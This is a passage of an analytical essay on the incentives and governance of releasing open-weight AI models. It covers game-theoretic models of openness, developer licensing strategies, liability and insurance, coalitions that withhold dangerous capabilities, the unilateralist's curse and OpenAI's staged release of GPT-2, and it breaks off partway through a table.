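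According to Commey, a developer that controls access to its model protects its subscriptions, its data about how people use the model, and its hold on customers who find it hard to leave. It keeps these advantages whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A developer that publishes its model can attract outside programmers, set a technical standard or drive down the price of a rival's product, while misuse harms other people. A cloud company, which rents out computing power, can profit either way. Commey concludes that a laboratory's own preference is a poor guide to what is best for society.

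### Openness in a development race

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when opening a model helps a developer win. Their players are companies or countries that compete to lead in AI. Each chooses whether to open its model or keep it closed, and one version of the game also allows partial openness, such as publishing only the weights. Opening brings a player bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that helps it recruit. It also lets rivals study the model and build on it. Player *i* ends up at

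$$\mu_i = d_i + \delta_i a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \Delta_{ji} a_j$$

Here *dᵢ* is player *i*'s position if nobody opens a model, and *aᵢ* is 1 if player *i* opens its model and 0 if it doesn't. A player that opens gains δᵢ from the community's help, and Δⱼᵢ is what player *i* learns from player *j*'s open model. The winner takes all, so each player cares about its distance from its best rival. It opens its model if the community's help improves its own position more than opening improves that rival's.

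Suppose three players start closed, with capability scores of 100, 90 and 70. If the third opens, it gains 5 points, the second gains 6, and the leader gains only 2 because it has little to learn from the third. The third is now 27 points behind the leader instead of 30, so it benefits from opening. If the leader opens instead, it also gains 5, but the second player gains 12 and the leader's advantage shrinks from 10 to 3, so the leader stays closed.

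Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that players far enough behind have a reason to open when everyone else is closed. But determining whether a race has any stable outcome in which someone opens is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case, though standard software can solve small examples. If players can choose any degree of openness, a stable outcome always exists.

The game leaves out misuse. It measures social welfare by total scientific progress, which the third player's release raises by 13 units. Suppose the release also does 20 units of harm and the third player bears a tenth of it. The third player still publishes, because it gains 3 units and bears only 2 units of harm, even though the total harm exceeds the 13 units of progress. The game also assumes that players care only about the best rival, so the third player loses nothing by helping the second. That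 may not be true of Moonshot, since DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with it for many of the same customers.

### A developer, its adapters and a regulator

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) covers the companies that build on a release. In it, a generalist develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it to a particular field, such as medicine or law. Before they act, a regulator sets a threshold for how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty for models below it. The penalty represents legal duties from which open models are exempt, as some are under the European Union's AI Act.

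The generalist and specialist then bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything published without restrictions), and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it. More openness makes the model easier to improve, but leaves the specialist with more of the cost of running it. By making the model more open, the generalist saves on hosting and gains reputation, but collects less revenue and has to prepare the model for release.

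Without regulation, the generalist prefers to keep a strong model closed, because customers will pay for it as it is. The generalist may partly open a weak model, because the specialist's improvements are then worth more than the lost fees. Qiu and colleagues cite Google as an example, since it publishes less capable open models alongside its stronger closed ones.

If the specialist's improvements are small, the penalty that would make the generalist indifferent between staying closed and meeting the threshold is roughly

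$$p = tA(1 + r - e - c)$$

Here *t* is the threshold and *A* is the model's performance. Per unit of performance, opening the model costs the generalist its share of the revenue, *r*, plus 1 for preparing the release, but it gains reputation *e* and saves running costs *c*. With *t* at 0.5, *r* at 0.5, *e* at 0.15 and *c* at 0.01, the generalist opens a model with a performance of 1 only if the penalty exceeds 0.67, and one with a performance of 5 only if it exceeds 3.35. If the penalty is lower, the generalist pays it and stays closed, so regulation costs it money without making anything more open. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, it may withdraw the model.

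Well-chosen rules can leave both companies better off when models are weak, by pushing the generalist into an arrangement it wouldn't otherwise have chosen. When models are strong, rules can at best move value from the generalist to the specialist.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks. Their regulator penalises closed models to encourage openness, which raises *g*, the gain from release, for any developer considering it, whether or not its model is dangerous. Under the formula, a modest penalty leads developers to release the commercially weakest models first, which is somewhat reassuring. But a commercially weak model can still be good at something dangerous, so an exemption for open models should depend on safety tests as well as openness.

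### Openness and the option of pausing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and ideas. He expected it to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but he worried about the final stage of a race to build AI that surpasses humans in general ability.

If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Bostrom imagines that making an AI system safe takes six months of work after it is otherwise complete. A developer with a two-year lead could do this work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by someone less careful. The same applies if safety measures make the system slower or less capable. With more competitors, it is also harder for all of them to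 agree to wait, and more likely that at least one will go ahead regardless.

Bostrom also sees a benefit in closer competition, which makes it less likely that one company or a small group will control advanced AI and its consequences. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom thinks a world with many independent powers may be unable to protect itself if technology makes attack much easier than defence.

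This argument applies less well to published weights than to published methods. As Scott Alexander pointed out, people who download a model can use it but can't easily train a better one. But many releases include both weights and methods. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights with a 47-page report on its training techniques and the systems needed to run the model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

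In *An open letter to Dario* (September 2026), the software engineer Jake Gold argued that openness could slow the AI race. He asked Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, with an exemption for models used only internally. Bostrom's paper suggests how such a law might work. One developer's decision to be more open probably speeds up progress, but a rule binding every developer also reduces the profits that pay for research, so it could speed progress up or slow it down.

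The proposal has a serious drawback for dangerous capabilities because it would require the leading developers to publish their strongest public models on the first day, when no one has a substitute and release helps attackers most. Developers could avoid this only by keeping those models to themselves, which would also deny them to outside defenders.

### Why followers publish

Moonshot began with a closed model. According to Graham and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope*, that model attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. Few Americans had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap. In July 2026, its Kimi K3 model was on the front page of the New York Times.

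Moonshot also gave up less revenue than a larger company would have. It didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, and it stopped selling new subscriptions after 48 hours of heavy demand, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions*. Some customers would never have sent confidential data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot's *g* in the condition above was large because openness brought it attention and lost it few sales.

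What a developer gains from open release changes as its models improve and other companies make money from them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone download and modify the model, and companies can use it internally for free. But a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue from all sources exceeds $20 million over 12 months. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, points out that a start-up with $19 million in revenue, all from hosting models, would be exempt, while a cloud giant that had just started to offer Kimi K3 would not.

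Moonshot then began talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and sought up to 30 per cent of their revenue from hosting the model. 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026), citing Reuters, says the talks are at an early stage and the companies are still discussing how to audit usage. The value of Moonshot's share also depends on whether it is calculated before or after costs. If a customer spends $100 and the chips and bandwidth cost $60, 30 per cent of the full payment is $30, but 30 per cent of what remains after costs is $12. The talks match the bargain in Qiu and colleagues' model, except that Moonshot is trying to keep a share of the revenue after publishing the weights.

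Other Chinese developers have found different ways to earn money. DeepSeek kept a permissive licence for V4-Pro but raised its own peak-time prices by 350 per cent, relying on its low running costs to keep customers. Z.ai also kept a permissive licence for GLM-5.3-Flash. It had raised its prices by 83 per cent in early 2026, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that usage then rose by 400 per cent. This shows that a company can publish weights and still sell access to its models, though the higher prices may still have done some damage, because demand for AI was growing quickly at the time.

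It is uncertain whether open release can pay for the next generation of models. A commentary in Caixin Global calls the business model deeply flawed because developers subsidise their competitors and new entrants can use others' open models without helping to pay for them. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* quotes an analyst at Counterpoint Research who called an open model "a powerful distribution strategy, but it is not a complete business model". Chinese companies charge so little that some lose more money as they gain users.

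These licences raise the developer's *g* by collecting money from large, law-abiding companies, but they leave *H* almost unchanged, so none of them makes a dangerous release safer. Bans on particular uses are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

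### Why Alibaba and OpenAI keep their best models closed

Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can serve many more customers than Moonshot. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, its first major model without open weights, while its cloud chief, Eddie Wu, promised to keep publishing Qwen models and to make Qwen the "operating system of the AI era", according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud targets full-stack AI dominance*.

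Releasing small models and withholding the flagship both bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) explains that small open models attract developers, who then rent Alibaba's computers when their products need more power. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion by January 2026. Alibaba wants $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years, and offering its flagship only on its own cloud helps it pursue that target.

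Alibaba has released the weights of some flagship models and withheld those of others. In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, it announced that Qwen3.8 would have open weights. It published the flagship version with licence conditions for large businesses and a smaller version with almost none. In November it released Qwen4-Max, which it said outperformed Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, but kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that smaller versions would follow soon.

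The race model would predict roughly this pattern, in which Alibaba opens its flagship when it falls behind a rival and closes it when it thinks it is ahead. Three releases are too few to prove that competition was the reason. Alibaba also strengthened Qwen4-Max's security after incidents raised concerns about open-weight models, so safety may have played a part. Commercial interest alone is enough to explain the decision, so it is hard to tell how much safety mattered.

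OpenAI similarly published gpt-oss but only sells access to its best models. A weaker model would earn little as a paid service when customers have many free alternatives, but publishing one wins goodwill and gives developers an American option. Publishing the best model would let every cloud company sell OpenAI's main product. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that the company had not explained.

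Withholding models for commercial reasons is an unreliable safety policy, because the model that earns the most is not necessarily the one that could do the most harm. On the biology test described earlier, the open model gpt-oss did almost as well as the closed model that OpenAI was protecting.

### What governments gain from open models

Open models help the American government by increasing sales of American chips, cloud services and software, which people need to use any model. This benefit has little to do with the profits of the companies that train the models. Bostrom had described the same incentive for companies, using the example of a mining firm that profits from a new technique, even if rivals copy it, because it owns ore that the technique makes accessible. Nvidia, which sells the chips, organised the July letter in favour of open weights.

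Open models also spread American technology abroad. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models and the export of complete American systems to allies, while calling for stricter controls on chips, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A national security memorandum of June 2026 directed federal agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling systems that their missions rely on. An agency can do this by running an open model itself.

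China gains foreign users for its companies, and influence in countries that can't afford American models. Its 2025 action plan on AI governance promoted international open-source communities and help for developing countries. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in a speech at a Shanghai conference, but also warned about AI, according to The Wire China. Herald Business describes a debate in China about how to get the strategic benefits of worldwide use while keeping the economic benefits at home. The commentary in Caixin Global proposes charging foreign cloud companies for Chinese models and exempting domestic ones. Moonshot's $20 million threshold already partly has that effect, because it applies to nearly every American cloud company but not to SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, which had revenue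 of about $7.7 million in 2025.

The American and Chinese governments control different stages of AI development and use. American chip controls can slow the training of future Chinese models, but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. Chinese rules require public AI services in China to control content and handle incidents, and some services must pass security assessments. But these rules give Beijing no way to recall copies of a model from abroad.

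A state's share of the harm depends heavily on the capability. If criminals use a Chinese model mainly to attack companies in Europe and America, China bears little of the damage and may release the model even when the total harm is large. A pandemic would reach China too, and with about a sixth of the world's people, China would bear about a sixth of the harm if everyone were equally exposed. A commercial gain large enough to outweigh that is hard to imagine. A purely self-interested government should therefore be much more cautious about releasing biological capabilities than hacking capabilities. Amodei similarly says in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest as well.

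### Does Anthropic warn about open models to protect its business?

Anthropic sells access to closed models at high prices, and cheap open models threaten that business. Critics say this is why Anthropic warns about open models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI has the same interest. It signed the July letter but, according to The Decoder, is reportedly still lobbying against open weights.

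Amodei replies that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open models, although a ban on Chinese ones would protect it from competition. He most fears that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, and that danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The safety tests he wants would also apply to Anthropic's models, and would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

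The reply addresses the charge of wanting a ban, but not the wider suspicion. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Both would hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Giving open and closed models the same tests can also favour closed ones, because their developers can use filters and monitoring to pass, and a model loses these protections once it is published. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

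Anthropic has also taken positions with drawbacks for its own business. It backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and public reports, with penalties for companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. The Decoder notes that Amodei's warnings about his own company's models helped prompt the government order that took them offline in June, for nearly three weeks according to Axios. These drawbacks count against a purely cynical reading of Anthropic's motives, though the company, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can.

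Anthropic's decision to keep its models closed is weak evidence that they are dangerous, because it would lose so much by releasing them that it would withhold harmless ones too. Moonshot's decision to publish is equally weak evidence of safety. Tests by people who gain nothing from the result are more useful, and the American and British government institutes have confirmed much of what Anthropic says about hacking. There is much less independent evidence on biology, where Amodei's argument matters most.

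### Liability, insurance and public money

Legal liability raises *s*, the developer's share of the harm. Suppose a release would do 100 units of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 20. If it would gain 25 from the release, it publishes. If courts would make it pay for another 30 units of harm, it would bear 50 and so withholds the release. Commey notes that while liability is weak, the developer doesn't take the harm to other people into account.

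A company liable for a disaster can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. A company worth $2 billion could pay only $2 billion, even if the law made it liable for everything. Its expected cost is therefore $2 million, or 2 per cent of the expected harm. Ordinary liability deters least when the developer is small and the potential disaster is large.

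Compulsory insurance would help with this. If the law required $20 billion of cover, a fair premium in the example would be about $20 million, and the developer would have to pay it before publishing. A release worth $10 million to the developer would no longer be worthwhile. A developer that cut the chance of disaster to one in 10,000 would pay about $2 million, so it would have a reason to make the model safer first. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any from AI-assisted disasters. They would have to rely on safety tests, and might refuse to insure the worst cases at any price.

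Victims would also have to show which model an attacker used, which is difficult when nobody keeps logs. Many developers are abroad, beyond the reach of the victims' courts. Moonshot may be easier to reach because it is seeking revenue. Graham and Xu argue that its new licence brings a new risk for the company, because American cloud companies must make a deal with it before selling Kimi K3, and the US government can regulate such deals. A government could, for example, allow only models whose developers had bought insurance. This would put pressure on developers that want American customers, but not on those that publish for free and want no contract.

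Liability can also make developers too cautious, because they would pay for the harm without receiving most of the benefit. In the earlier table, full liability stops the harmful release, because the developer that wants wide adoption would gain 25 from it and pay 100. But the developer that sells access still withholds its useful model, and releasing it would now also add 20 in liability.

Public funding can correct this. If a government also paid each developer what its release is worth to everyone else, the seller of access would receive 90, lose 30 in fees and pay 20 for harm, so it would publish. The other developer would gain 70 but pay 100 for harm, so it would still hold back. With both policies, each developer would do what is best for the public.

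No government can measure these amounts precisely. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to countries' economic output in the long run, but say that few studies measure the economic effect of open-weight AI. A more practical scheme would give developers money or public computing power for publishing useful models that had passed tests for dangerous capabilities. This support would replace some of the fees a developer loses by opening a safe model, without rewarding anyone for publishing a dangerous one.

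## What a coalition that holds back can achieve at each size

Liability and subsidies change what a single developer chooses, but when several developers can build the same dangerous capability, any one of them can expose the public by publishing it, because anyone can then copy it. A coalition of developers or states that agree to withhold the capability can delay this exposure. The length of the delay depends on how many actors stay outside the coalition and how close they are to having the capability.

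### The best release and the weakest restraint

In the usual theory of public goods, the community gets the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. The community gets the largest single contribution under the best-shot rule and the smallest under the weakest-link rule, which applies, for example, when each person looks after one link of a chain.

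Published capability follows the best-shot rule, which means that the strongest published model sets the level available to the public. Suppose three developers have models that score 100, 80 and 60 on a test of some dangerous skill. If all three publish, the best public model scores 100. If only the strongest developer holds back, the best public model scores 80. If the two weaker developers hold back and the strongest publishes, the best public model still scores 100, so their restraint achieves nothing. Keeping a capability out of circulation follows the weakest-link rule, because it fails if even one developer publishes.

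Hirshleifer showed that communities provide too little of a public good under the usual rule. He also showed that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who neglects his link loses the chain's protection too, and larger under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else to make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), confirmed the pattern. Free riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing, was least common under the weakest-link rule.

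This is mildly encouraging for restraint, since a developer that publishes a dangerous model also loses the safety of a world without it. But the developer may also gain customers and prestige, which can be worth more to it than its share of the lost safety.

Real releases probably don't quite follow the pure best-shot rule. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extreme cases, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations between them. A second model that is no more capable than the first may still run on cheaper hardware or refuse fewer requests, so withholding it can do a little good.

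### Ten equal developers

Suppose that ten developers have the same capability and that each, if left to itself, publishes at a rate *r* of 0.5 a year, which means an average wait of two years. They decide independently, and the rate stays constant. If *k* of the *n* developers form a coalition and never publish, the rates of the others add up, as the rates of attackers' different routes did earlier. The average time until the first release is

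$$\frac{1}{(n-k)\,r}$$

The last column of the table assumes the release would do the same amount of harm every year from then on and uses a discount rate of 5 per cent.

| Members | Average wait | Added by the latest member | Chance of no release in the first year | Share of the harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 years | – | 0.7% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.4 years | 0.8 months | 8% | 2% |
| 8 | 1 year | 4 months | 37% | 5% |
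| 9 | 2 years | 12 months | 61% | 9% |
| 10 | No release | Everything after that | 100% | 100% |

If five of ten developers hold back, the wait for a release doubles, but only from about ten weeks to about five months. The ninth developer to join adds 12 months, more than the first eight combined. Even if nine hold back without fail, they avoid only 9 per cent of a permanent harm, because the wait is still only two years.

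The pattern gives leverage to whoever joins last. If the others value each month of delay at 1 unit, they would pay up to 12 units to recruit the ninth member but only about a quarter of a unit to recruit the first. Since all ten are equally capable, this difference depends only on when they join, so each has a reason to let the others join first.

The table also assumes that members keep their weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). If each member of the coalition leaks its model at a rate of 0.05 a year, all ten developers keep the capability from becoming public for two years on average, no longer than nine did with perfect security. Nine members with one outsider do so for just over a year. A large coalition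 therefore gains a lot from better security, and admitting a careless member can cancel part of the delay that the new member's promise brings.

The formula also assumes that outsiders' release times are independent. If several outsiders are waiting for the same event, such as a court ruling or a delivery of chips, there are fewer separate chances of an early release than the formula counts, and the average wait is longer.

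Partial restraint does better when slowing down reduces the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing to build very advanced AI. The scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if all three race. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If a rule held all three to that pace, the chance would fall to 6 per cent, so one laboratory slowing alone achieves 27 per cent of the possible reduction.

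That is close to a third because Gan adds the laboratories' hazards together, so each laboratory's caution removes most of its own part of the danger, whatever the others do. But a developer that withholds a model removes no danger if someone else publishes an equally good one. The 75 per cent is an illustrative assumption, and the proportion one laboratory achieves is the more useful result here.

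### When some developers are closer than others

Developers rarely reach a capability at the same time. Suppose that one has it now and three others are 3, 6 and 12 months away, and that each publishes it as soon as it can unless it has joined the coalition. The capability then stays unpublished until the first developer outside the coalition reaches it.

| Members, by months from the capability | Number of members | Delay |
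|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 months |
| 0 and 3 | 2 | 6 months |
| 3, 6 and 12 | 3 | None |
| 0, 6 and 12 | 3 | 3 months |
| 0, 3 and 6 | 3 | 12 months |
| 0, 3, 6 and 12 | 4 | No release |

A coalition of three developers can delay release by a year or not at all, depending on which three join. The leader alone can delay it longer than its three followers can together. The developer that is 12 months away adds no delay until all the others have joined. After that, any delay beyond 12 months depends on it.

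An organiser should therefore recruit the developers closest to the capability first and stop at the first refusal, because developers further behind add nothing while a closer one remains outside the coalition. The number of signatures on a pledge is therefore a poor measure of its effect. If only the leading closed developers held back today, the lags measured in 2026 suggest that an open-weight model would match them in roughly three to seven months.

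### The unilateralist's curse

A large number of possible releasers is dangerous even if all of them want what is best for the public, because the outcome depends on the judgement of the most optimistic one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century but did not. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

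Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the object's value. In their model, each of *N* actors estimates an initiative's value to everyone and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent random error.

Suppose that publishing a certain model is truly worth −1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly favours release if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is

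$$1 - 0.84^N$$

That is 58 per cent with five actors and 82 per cent with ten. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards release. The group publishes too often because the actor with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

Commercial interest makes this worse. If each of the five actors also counts a private gain of half a unit, each favours release 31 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one publishes rises to 84 per cent.

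The curse is weaker when actors make the same mistakes. If all ten relied on one faulty safety test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 16 per cent, the same as for a single actor. If half the variance of each actor's error is shared by all ten, the chance is about 54 per cent. Developers read each other's research and use many of the same benchmarks, so the 82 per cent figure, which assumes independent errors, is probably too high for them. But shared mistakes are also dangerous, because coalition members who are all wrong in the same way can't correct each other.

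The model also assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it and that nobody can block anyone else from releasing. The second assumption does not hold in a country whose government can stop developers from publishing.

### When many possible releasers are an advantage

If the release is truly worth +1, a large group does better by the same arithmetic. A single developer would wrongly withhold the model 16 per cent of the time, but all five would do so only about once in 10,000 cases. Supporters of open weights can fairly say that when there are several independent publishers, one company's excessive caution is less likely to keep a useful model from being released.

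Safety methods are an example of what *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the flipside of the curse. If one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, others are likely to adopt it. Because one good contribution is enough, a coalition that withholds dangerous capabilities has good reason to let its members publish defences without asking permission.

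When every member has a veto, the curse is reversed, and one member's misjudgment can block a beneficial action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The next table applies their assumptions to a coalition of five developers that can bind its members.

| Who has to favour release | Publishes a model worth −1 | Publishes a model worth +1 |
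|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| One member, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five | About 0.01% | 42% |

Giving everyone a veto prevents nearly all harmful releases, but it also blocks more than half of the beneficial ones. That may be acceptable for a capability that could start an epidemic, where one harmful release does far more harm than blocking several beneficial ones. For most models, a majority vote is much better than either extreme.

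A vote binds only the developers who take part. If five developers decide by majority and another five each decide alone, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes the harmful model is 59 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if all ten decide alone. The coalition reduces the risk, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the five developers outside it.

### Remedies for well-meaning developers

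Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before they decide whether to release a capability. This removes disagreements that come from one side knowing something the other doesn't, but people who have seen all the same evidence often still disagree. Sharing may also be impossible, because explaining why a capability is dangerous can mean revealing how it works.

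An actor can also set a higher bar for how valuable it must estimate a model to be before releasing it. If a developer is the only one in favour of a release, that is evidence that it has overestimated the value. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high the bar should be when true values are scattered symmetrically around zero, with the same spread as the errors. With two actors, each should release only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. For four actors, the higher bar cuts the chance that any of them publishes the model worth −1 from 50 to about 9 per cent, and they still publish the model worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time. This requires no communication, but each actor must know roughly how many others there are and trust them to use the same bar.

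The third method is to defer to a group decision while still disagreeing with it. The group can follow a law, hold a vote or let one chosen member decide. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

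National laws solve only part of the problem. If every developer obeys its own government, the decision to release passes to governments, and the one that judges the release most favourably is the most likely to allow it. It is also unclear who should vote on a release. A vote among developers that have the capability leaves out those that chose not to build it because they thought it dangerous, as well as everyone who would suffer from its misuse.

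Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best objection, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies were often too deferential, which a tendency to act alone corrected.

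That answer suggests looking at the incentives each developer already has. A developer that sells access to its best model has strong reasons to withhold it, so a little more willingness to publish might do good in that case. A follower that needs attention and would lose little revenue by publishing is under pressure to publish, and the curse adds to that pressure.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 comes closest to a historical test of holding back. The company published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

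By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several of them held back without any formal agreement. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of their own model, Grover.

Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Sharing reasons worked here as Bostrom and colleagues hoped it would.

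Not everyone held back. *OpenGPT-2*, a post by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a replication of GPT-2 by two Brown University students who had no earlier experience with language models. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and the students published the model in August. They reasoned that so many others could do the same that secrecy would fail, and that large models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions and got no answer. OpenAI complained that it was hard to know whom to approach in other organisations, and that such conversations meant speaking openly about proprietary systems.

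The public thus had a model comparable to the full GPT-2 about six months after the announcement, three months before OpenAI published its own. At least half a dozen groups could have released such a model, and most held back, but one release was enough to make the capability public. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had published larger models, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Withholding the model for those last months can't have protected many people.

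The episode is much weaker evidence that restraint was worthwhile. The nine months produced useful knowledge but no dependable defence. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its partners had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers in a survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the previous version, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

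If publishing GPT-2 did little harm, the Brown students' decision was neither a mistake nor an example of the curse. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, later stressed how hard it is to predict when such harms will arrive and how severe they will be (quoted in Willison 2024). In the model above, this difficulty corresponds to large errors, which make both harmful releases and needless restraint more common.

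In 2019, many people could find $50,000 for computing, but today only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. A coalition now needs fewer members, but each has much more money at stake.

### When a delay is worth having although release is certain

If somebody outside the coalition will eventually publish, restraint can only delay the release. Suppose a release would bring 6 units of ordinary benefit a year and do 12 units of harm a year until defenders catch up, which takes them two years of work. If nobody prepares during a one-year delay, the same 24 units of harm arrive a year later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that postponement is worth about 1 unit, but the public loses 6 units of benefit. If defenders do half of their work during the year, the delay also prevents 12 units of harm, and the public gains about 6 units overall.

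Defenders can make some preparations, such as building vaccine factories, without the new model, but they usually need that model or one like it to find the flaws it would expose. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, represent this as a race between an attacker exploiting a flaw and a defender repairing it.

Landolt and colleagues found that the defender benefits from having better AI than the attacker, and that improving both sides' AI equally brings no benefit and can leave the defender worse off. Both sides have the same model whether a coalition publishes its new one immediately or withholds it from everyone. A coalition that withholds its model from defenders too therefore wastes much of the time it gains. The figures rest on estimates from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

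A delay can also be too short, or start too late, for defenders to use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calculates the chance that they finish in time. Let defenders complete their protection at a rate of μ a year, let adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and let the delay last τ years. The chance that defenders finish before either the substitute or the release arrives is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

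If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a one-year delay succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. A longer delay would hardly help, because the chance of success can't exceed one in nine. When adversaries are that much faster, the coalition should spend its effort on helping defenders work faster.

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, the chance of success is 42 per cent after three months, 60 per cent after six, 70 per cent after a year and 72 per cent after two years, so most of the gain comes early. If success is worth 100 units and each month of waiting subtracts 3, a three-month delay is worth 33 units, a six-month delay 42, a one-year delay 34 and a two-year delay almost nothing. The best delay is just under seven months.

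The same reasoning shows how large a coalition has to be. The table below assumes ten equal developers, as before, and defenders who start work at once with everything they need. It gives the chance that the defenders finish before the first outsider publishes, for a defence that takes about five months on average, as patching might, and for one that takes five years, as a new vaccine might.

| Members | Defence takes about 5 months | Defence takes 5 years |
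|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% |
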